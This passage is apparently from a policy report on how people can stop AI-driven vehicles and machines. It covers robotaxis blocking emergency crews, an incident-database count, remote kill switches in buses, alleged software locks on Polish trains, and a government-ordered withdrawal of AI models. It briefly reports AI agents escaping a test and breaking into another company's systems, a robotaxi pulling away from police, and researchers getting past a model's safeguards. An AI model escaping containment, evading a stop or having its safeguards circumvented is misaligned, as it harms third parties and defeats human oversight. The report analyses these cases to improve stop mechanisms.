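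A station assistant on the platform could have let everyone out by using a valve on the outside of the train that opens the doors. The rule book allowed staff to use the valve in an emergency but did not define an emergency, and the assistant believed that opening the doors required the station manager's permission. The assistant radioed for it at 17:44:59. Nine seconds later passengers began to leave through the gaps between the cars, and about twenty seconds after that someone on the platform broke a window. The manager, who was closing the station gates beside a noisy road, heard only part of the request. At 17:47:20 the control centre told the assistant to open the doors.

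By then about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers had got out by themselves, and a few reported minor injuries. The platform is 3.7 metres wide and has a track on each side. A train had pulled in on the other side by chance, which made it less likely that anyone would fall onto that track.

In both incidents the passengers used the alarm properly and it stopped the train, but they got no answer and had no way out. At Clapham Common the wait for permission lasted 141 seconds. A clear rule that platform staff may open the doors when they see smoke would have removed that wait.

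After Holland Park, London Underground trained drivers with a scenario in which a suspected fire led passengers to climb out. It dropped the scenario in 2016, before the Clapham Common driver trained. Eyles (2015), writing for the rail regulator, had already recorded all six Holland Park recommendations as implemented. One of them concerned the design of the alarm, which London Underground reviewed without proposing further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*. Stewart (2025) reported to the investigators that two of the three newer recommendations were still open in April 2025, nearly two years after Clapham Common. Regulators evidently need to check, some years after closing a recommendation, that the remedy is still in place.

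A driverless shuttle would have nobody in the cab to answer an alarm, so the alarm should immediately confirm that the call was received and announce where the vehicle will stop, before a remote operator picks up. The operator's screen should group alarms from the same vehicle so that seven calls appear as one emergency.

### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

Police officers and ambulance crews have more authority than train passengers, but they also depend on someone they cannot see when a driverless car is in their way. On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the American road safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless systems. His letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes a clear pattern over several months of driverless cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison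 rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month.

NHTSA's letter names no company and gives no number of incidents, so it is good evidence that the agency considers the problem serious, but not of how often it occurs. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the letter specified no penalties. NHTSA did warn that it would use its enforcement powers against developers who did not fix significant safety problems.

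The robotaxi that an officer drove away during the Austin shooting in March was apparently not the only one in the way. *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports that the ambulance had to take another route. Between 2:10 and 2:30 a.m., firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars blocking emergency routes nearby. Clearing six cars by hand takes six people or several trips, at a scene where three people had died and fifteen were wounded. A geofencing order of the kind California now allows would suit that situation better, provided the cars could still find a way out.

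In December 2025 a Waymo drove through a stand-off in Los Angeles while officers held a suspect at gunpoint, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was holding back motorway traffic near San Francisco to clear debris when a Waymo tried to get past. Officers steered their patrol cars into its path until it stopped trying to pass. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the patrol had no contact with the company before or after the incident. California's rules entitle officers to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, but a car can drive through a gap in three seconds. The officers succeeded because they had several cars to block it with, which a firefighter on foot would not have.

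AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* describes an empty Waymo facing a fire engine at a hotel driveway on 14 September. The two autumn incidents show that the July letter did not end the problem, but they are not enough to tell whether it is getting better or worse. That would require a count of the emergency scenes that driverless cars pass without trouble.

Railways once gave people at the scene detonators, small explosive charges that went off when a wheel ran over them, so that they could stop an approaching train without reaching its driver. Perez describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required a driver who heard a detonator to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal. Guards, gatekeepers and other staff likely to be near an obstruction had to carry detonators on duty.

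Flares and cones do the same job on a road. People can use them without a telephone, a password or help from the company, so a car that fails to recognise them is a serious problem. A driverless car that cannot reliably interpret a flare could follow the detonator rule and treat it as an order to stop. It would also need a rule for getting out of the way, because a car that stops in front of a fire engine still blocks it.

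The normal procedure for traffic tickets also does not work when nobody is at the wheel, according to the San Francisco police manual, Centrum.cz reports. California officers can now file a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must pass on to the motor vehicle department. These notices could eventually supply the numbers missing from NHTSA's letter. NHTSA's announcement of the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, lists as progress a proposed brake standard under which cars could be built without a brake pedal, which the officer in Austin relied on.

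Waymo has said that it works with first responders to improve how its cars handle road hazards, and that it has remote assistance and emergency response teams. It also says that its cars are safer overall than human drivers. That may well be true, but crash statistics would not include the harm caused when a car delays an ambulance without crashing.

According to Waymo, its remote staff give a car context and suggestions while the car keeps control. This avoids steering over an unreliable radio link, but the person answering a firefighter's call may be unable to move the car directly. Bad advice can also cause a correctly stopped car to drive on. In January 2026, according to Centrum.cz's account of the federal investigation, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote worker gave the car wrong information in response to its query. Markey (2026), a US senator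 who questioned the companies, found that their standards and qualifications for remote staff vary widely, and urged NHTSA to investigate.

The companies can fix these faults across a whole fleet at once. Perez cites the 2023 recall of about two million Teslas over their automated steering, which was carried out through a software update that added alerts and restrictions while every car stayed on the road. A similar update could enable robotaxis to recognise a police traffic break. The remote teams that Waymo describes help after a car has misread a scene, but they do not by themselves make the next misreading less likely.

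### Perez's count of 1,213 AI incidents

Individual cases cannot show how often people fail to stop an AI system. Perez tried to find out using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents, and he worked through them in four steps.

1. He used 80 incidents to develop his questions and set them aside, which left 1,400.
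2. Two AI models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answered the questions for every incident without seeing each other's answers. Was the AI central to the harm? What stopped it, if anything? If nothing did, could something have done so, and what was missing?
3. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm.
4. He settled disagreements by rules fixed before he applied them to the whole set, though after he had looked at the disagreements in 200 incidents. Where the models disagreed about an autonomous system or a physical harm, he decided the case himself.

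Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%. Organisations stopped it in most of the other 241. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, public agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Technical stops built into the system halted it in only 32, or 13% of the 241.

It is hard to distinguish incidents in which someone stopped the machine from those in which no one did. In 2016 a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but this counts as no stop because the harm was already over. Uber suspended its test programme in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and this counts as a stop, although Uber, like the mall, acted after the harm was done and before any further injury.

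The models also classified the incidents by whether a stop had been feasible, and none was classified as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available, and what was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
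|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

The pattern for autonomous systems is similar to the one for physical harm, with technical means missing in 30 of 35 cases. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a tested result.

Fewer than half of the 51 physical cases involve vehicles (15) or robots (nine). Eighteen involve chatbots, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice. Perez's two main examples are the mall robot and a Tesla that drove under a lorry its cameras had failed to distinguish from a bright sky. Both machines lacked the technology to detect the hazard in time. A red button would not have helped in either case, because the collision came before anyone knew that the machine had made a mistake.

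The size of the legal column depends on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and other fabricated content spread through platforms as legal gaps. He reasoned that the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. He acknowledges that a reader who gives more weight to the difficulty of screening such content would move many of these cases to the technical column.

The two models agreed only moderately. They gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and about whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often match. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement, and 0.32 for feasibility.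 Perez recorded the choice between legal and technical gaps only after settling the disagreements, so there is no kappa for it.

Two models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which both had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the answer for five. The error rate across all incidents is probably lower. The main result is more reliable than the finer distinctions. Resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

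A bigger problem, as with accident reports, is that incidents may be less likely to reach the database when someone stops the system in time. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people prevent harm in 900 of 1,000 dangerous situations by stopping the system, and that 2% of these successes are reported, compared with 80% of the 100 failures. The database would then contain 18 successes and 80 failures, so people would appear to fail 82% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The database does include some near misses, but nobody knows how many.

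This bias also affects the finding that more autonomous systems are stopped more often. Of the autonomous systems, 32% were stopped, compared with 18% of those with no autonomy. Perez cannot tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Journalists may also be more likely to report a stop when it involves a robotaxi company suspending its service. He found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a San Francisco police officer in 2022, though it may simply have misinterpreted the officer.

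### What a button for strangers can do

These records support putting a stop button on machines that people can reach, but they also show that it would solve few emergencies. A button would have done little for the ambulance crew in Austin, who needed the car to move, and nothing for the officers in Los Angeles, who could not have reached a button on a passing car. Perez's five categories of stop do not separate out bystanders, so his count cannot show how often a bystander helped.

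Telling people about the button is cheap, and the Boston cases give some reason to think it works. The message should be on the machine as well as on posters, because a pedestrian who meets a delivery vehicle has probably never seen the company's advertising. It should say that anyone may press the button, since people who see only a label such as "emergency stop" have to guess whether they are allowed to. A voice or light on the vehicle should then confirm the stop and indicate whether help is coming, because the Underground passengers pulled a clearly marked handle and still concluded that nobody was listening.

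Publicity will also attract pranksters. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each. If an accident is again a thousand times as harmful as a delay, the alarms would have to prevent one accident every four and a half years to justify this misuse. The case for the delivery vehicle's button should be easier to make, because stopping the vehicle mostly delays parcels, while stopping a train delays hundreds of passengers and the trains behind it.

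A fleet operator could test how the label on a stop button affects its use. It could fit the same button to all its vehicles, then randomly give half of them a plain label and the other half a label inviting anyone to press the button in an emergency. After a year, it could use logs and video to count the useful and needless stops under each label. Emergencies are rare, so a test on a single fleet might mainly measure needless stops, but operators cite those as their reason for keeping the buttons inconspicuous.

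## Remote switches held by makers and governments, and their security

Someone has to stand next to a delivery vehicle to press its stop button, but the maker, a government or a hacker may be able to halt it from another country, along with every other vehicle that runs the same software. Owners sometimes don't find out that this is possible until someone investigates.

### Ruter's tests of electric buses

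Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, has about 300 electric buses from the Chinese maker Yutong. In 2025 it tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL in an isolated environment inside a mountain. According to Ruter's account, *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (EMTA, 2025), the testers looked for the risks of spying through the cameras and interference with the control systems.

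The cameras had no internet connection. The Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, but the Dutch bus could not. Yutong had access to its bus's battery and power supply management system through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not report stopping one this way. According to the Finnish news report *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* by MTV Uutiset, nobody can use the link to steer a bus into an accident.

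Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". Its reasons, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, were that no physical connection links the bus's data unit to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates change only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, with the operator's approval. Part of this reply misses Ruter's point, because an electric bus cannot drive without battery power, even if its steering is protected. But the two companies do disagree about what an update can change. OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* reports that Ruter showed Yutong the findings before publication, and that Yutong's clarifications did not change the main ones. Yutong complained that Ruter communicated only on request and hesitantly, according to Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*.

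The choice of buses made the contrast between China and Europe look sharper than it is. An industry statement on transport.no (2025) objects that a new European bus would have contained many of the same components as the Chinese one. The consultancy EY later assessed buses from seven makers for Movia, Copenhagen's transport authority. It found real but manageable risks and no basis for rating Chinese buses as less secure, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* reports that Yutong now cites its top marks in that audit. The marks cover areas such as compliance with UN cybersecurity standards and the management of updates, and a company can do well in these while still being able to stop a bus remotely.

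Nobody has shown that Yutong or anyone else has used such a switch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers a remote shutdown technically possible but has no evidence of one, according to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*.

The simplest remedy is to remove the SIM card, and some Finnish bus companies have already cut the connection. They lose remote diagnostics and may have trouble getting warranty repairs, according to MTV Uutiset. Ruter chose a less drastic method, a firewall that can delay incoming signals long enough to inspect an update before the bus receives it. This is possible because the Yutong bus has only one route between its critical systems and the outside world.

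Blocking one party's remote access without cutting off another's will get harder as manufacturers integrate their systems more closely. On a driverless delivery vehicle, one mobile connection may carry the manufacturer's updates and the remote operator's video and stop command. Removing the SIM card would cut off both the manufacturer and the operator. The vehicle therefore needs separate channels, or at least separate permissions, so that the parcel company can block either one alone.

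### The locks on Newag's trains

The Polish manufacturer Newag is in dispute with an independent workshop, SPS, over trains that repeatedly failed to start after other companies had serviced them. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who announced in late 2023 that they had found undocumented locks in the trains' software. According to RAILTARGET, the locks allegedly disabled a train if it spent more than ten days at certain competitors' workshops, if someone replaced a part without authorisation, or after it had travelled a million kilometres.

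Newag denies disabling the trains. It demanded that operators withdraw the repaired ones, saying that hackers had tampered with them and they might be unsafe, a claim that 404 Media considers unsubstantiated. In a statement quoted by Railway Technology, Dragon Sector replied that it had not changed the code and that every train still ran on the original software.

Dragon Sector also said that nobody can update these trains remotely. If so, the alleged locks needed no live connection. A programmer could write the condition for locking into the software at the factory, and the train would apply it years later. A firewall like Ruter's would not have prevented this, because there would have been no incoming message to block.

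A manufacturer could justify some of the three alleged conditions more easily than others. A distance limit might be a reasonable maintenance interval if the owner knew about it, and an unsuitable part can be dangerous. A condition based on the workshop's address has no evident connection with safety, but it affects who earns money from repairs.

Newag sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector. In its copyright case, which opened on 28 August 2024, Newag demanded almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million), according to mjd.id.au (2024). Krechetov and Savenkova report that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for the time the trains stood idle, and that Poland's competition authority and prosecutors had taken up the matter. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts*, written about two years after the discovery, describes a second suit for $1.36 million over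 unfair competition and damage to Newag's reputation and other personal rights.

The copyright suit weakens Newag's safety argument. When the company warned about the repaired trains, it assumed that the researchers had tampered with them, but in the suit it states that they installed no modified software. A judgment on copyright might not settle who wrote the locks. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System* (2021) that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function. A court applying this ruling to the trains would have to decide whether a deliberate lock counts as an error and whether a workshop may act for the owner.

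### When a provider withdraws the model

The buses and trains have their controllers on board. Some newer machines send images or instructions to a large AI model on a provider's servers and act on its replies, so they lose part of their control system if the provider withdraws the model.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so.

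The order restricted AI models, not machines. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past a model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws and that the process was not transparent. The government has not published the directive, so outsiders know its reasoning mainly from Anthropic. A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

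If a German parcel company's delivery vehicles had used Fable 5 to plan their way around unusual obstacles, they would have lost access to it around midnight on a Friday. The order that cut it off arose from a dispute about software vulnerabilities, and the German licensing authority had no part in the order. Anthropic's other models kept running, but the company could not safely have switched to one overnight, because a vehicle tested with one model may behave differently with another.

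A vehicle that depends on a remote model must first be able to detect when the model becomes unavailable. Braking, the speed cap, the geofence and the runtime monitor all have to run on the vehicle, because they cannot wait for a reply that may not arrive. The vehicle also needs a stored map of places where it may stop and a simple controller that can drive it to one of them. After it parks, the stop button, the remote operator's commands and the emergency crews' means of moving it must all still work.

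If a model were withdrawn, a whole fleet would lose it at the same moment, and 200 vehicles pulling over together could block far more streets than the ten robotaxis that stopped in North Beach. Vehicles on easy stretches of road should finish their trip slowly under local control, and none should begin another. A withdrawal order could forbid new journeys immediately but give moving vehicles time to park, much as the order grounding the 737 MAX gave aircraft already in the air time to land. Ninety minutes would be enough for most delivery rounds, but only if the provider passed the warning on immediately.

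The model may also have changed by the time it returns. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique but also flags more harmless programming requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users are notified when this happens, but a vehicle's control program may have no instructions for handling the notice. The parcel company should repeat its tests before it reconnects the fleet.

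Storing a model on the vehicle avoids most of this dependence but makes it harder for the provider to withdraw a dangerous version. Whoever chooses a local model should still give the provider a way to warn every operator and offer a corrected version.

### Forged commands and locked-out rescuers

Polish trains brake automatically when they receive a particular radio signal, so a driver or signaller who sees a danger can stop all nearby trains at once. The system did not check who was sending the signal, and in August 2023 outsiders used it to halt more than 20 trains in the north-west of the country. Nobody was injured, but more false signals followed within days.

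An intruder can do more harm by removing a protection than by stopping a machine. In 2017 investigators found the malware Triton at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It targeted the safety controllers, which shut the plant down when conditions such as temperature or pressure become dangerous. Investigators found it after some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant. Without that fault, the plant might have kept running with safety controllers that would have failed in an emergency.

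After the attack, official American advice was to isolate safety controllers from other networks and to keep their physical key switch in the position that blocks reprogramming, except during planned changes. The same advice suits a delivery vehicle's runtime monitor. A key kept at the depot would prevent anyone from rewriting the monitor over the internet, but the provider would then need help from the depot's staff to correct a fault in the monitor.

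Authentication, a check on who sent a command, would have kept the Polish impostors out. But it can also keep out a fire crew from a neighbouring district whose credentials the fleet does not recognise, or a police officer whose code expired the day before. If a vehicle is dragging someone, neither has time to phone the company's support desk.

Whether it is worse to reject a genuine stop signal or accept a forged one depends partly on how many vehicles one signal can reach. Suppose emergency crews send 100 genuine stop signals a year, authentication wrongly rejects one in 50, and one rejection in ten leads to a serious accident. Authentication then causes 0.2 serious accidents a year. Suppose also that, without authentication, someone forges one signal a year, and one forced stop in a thousand causes an equally serious accident. Forgeries then cause one accident a year if each signal reaches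 1,000 vehicles, which makes authentication safer, but only 0.02 if each reaches 20. The two risks are equal at 200 vehicles, or at 20 if impostors forge ten signals a year.

These figures support an open button on each vehicle and authenticated commands for a fleet. Emergency crews could also carry a short-range transmitter that stops only the vehicles in one street, if engineers can guarantee its range.

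Several details affect how often authentication shuts out a rescuer. The vehicle should be able to check a credential without a network, because the emergency may have cut the connection. Credentials should also work across district boundaries. A single master code shared by every fire service would expose the whole fleet if it leaked, so each service needs its own code that the fleet operator can cancel separately. A recently expired credential could still be allowed to stop one vehicle, because the sender is more likely to be a careless official than an impostor. It should not move the vehicle or loosen a limit until a remote operator has confirmed who is using it.

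### The case for a remote switch

A remote switch is most useful when the same fault affects a whole fleet. If a faulty update makes 1,000 delivery vehicles misread a type of crossing, the provider can take them all out of service within minutes. A technician spending half an hour on each vehicle would need 500 hours. Regulators rely on the same speed when they accept a software update as a recall.

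Theft is the other common reason for stopping a vehicle remotely. General Motors says its OnStar service can prevent a stolen vehicle from restarting, or slow it to idling speed while leaving the brakes and steering working, according to OKDIARIO. Slowing the car is much safer than cutting all power on a motorway, because other drivers have time to react and the thief can steer to the roadside.

A command that prevents the next start is enough for most recalls and maintenance faults, and often for theft. It takes effect while the vehicle is parked, so a mistaken or forged command is much less likely to cause a crash than one that stops a moving vehicle. The provider needs to be able to stop a moving vehicle only when a fault makes continuing more dangerous than stopping, and even then the vehicle should stop in a safe place.

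### The case for local control

Remotely preventing vehicles from starting does far more harm when a city urgently needs them. In *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, notes that buses evacuate civilians and carry military personnel in a crisis. Its risk assessment finds that the maker's remote access is a weakness of modern buses wherever they come from, and that Chinese actors are unlikely to attack their own brands. But buses from countries that have no security cooperation with Norway could make up about 60% of the fleet by 2033. An attack on one large supplier could then disable a substantial share of the country's buses.

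The ministry wants public buyers to get a significant share of their buses from countries that Norway cooperates with. That would spread the risk, though a European maker's switch could also fail, or the wrong people could gain control of it. It would also be expensive. Movia estimated that avoiding Chinese electric buses would cost it 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year, according to The Straits Times. Letting operators block remote commands would address the weakness created by remote switches in buses of every make.

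The party with the remote switch may also be slower to understand what is happening. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The incident involved no vehicles, but local control of vehicles has a similar practical advantage. A depot manager who sees vehicles behaving strangely can keep them parked without first finding out whether the provider, an intruder or a bad update is responsible.

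### Comparing the safeguards

Operators, auditors and legal scholars have proposed safeguards for remote powers. The table applies five of them to the three disputes.

| Safeguard | Remote access to buses | Alleged locks on trains | Withdrawal of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local priority | The operator can delay or block a command | The owner can unlock its own train | Local software brings the vehicle to a safe place |
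| Notice | The operator sees each update in advance | The maker discloses every lock before the sale | The deployer has time to park its fleet |
| Logs | Both sides record each connection | The train records which condition stopped it | The vehicle records when replies ceased |
| Outside review | An auditor tests what the maker can reach | An inspector examines the software | A court or agency reviews the order |
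| Expiry | The maker's access closes after each update | A lock lapses unless the maker justifies it | The order lapses unless the government renews it |

Local priority offers the most protection when a remote command is wrong, but it needs limits. Only the verified operator should hold this power, because a thief could also be in the driver's seat. An operator that loses money on every parked vehicle may also ignore a justified recall. The parcel company could be allowed to postpone a ban on starting for 24 hours if it gives a reason and reports to the licensing authority, which could end the postponement at once. Local priority would not have restored Fable 5, because nobody at the depot can run a model that exists only on the provider's servers.

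Makers can easily give advance notice of recalls and planned updates. Advance notice defeats the purpose when the target is a thief, and it can expose an unrepaired security flaw. In those cases, the maker could inform the operator confidentially or immediately afterwards. Makers have no comparable excuse for hiding a permanent lock from the company that buys the machine.

Logs and outside review mostly help after something has gone wrong. If only the maker holds the log, the owner cannot use it to challenge the maker, so each should have a copy that the other cannot alter. An inspector could have settled the Newag dispute much earlier by comparing the software with a list of declared stop conditions before the trains entered service. According to Bussmagasinet, EY's report recommends that Movia write some of these safeguards into its contracts, including openness about remote access, prompt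 reports of security incidents and the ability to disconnect individual functions. A buyer has much more leverage to demand such terms before it orders 100 buses than after.

Expiry prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect. But when a remote stop expires, the vehicle should not start by itself. The decision to restart should return to the operator, who still has to check whether the original fault remains.

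Lee Der-Horng, a transport researcher at Zhejiang University, told The Straits Times that buyers should ask whether they could keep operating if their relationship with a supplier broke down. A parcel company can test this on private ground by cutting a few moving vehicles off from the provider and from any remote model, then checking that each one parks safely, that its stop button works and that a firefighter can move it. It should repeat the test after every major update, since a new version may need a connection that the old one did not.
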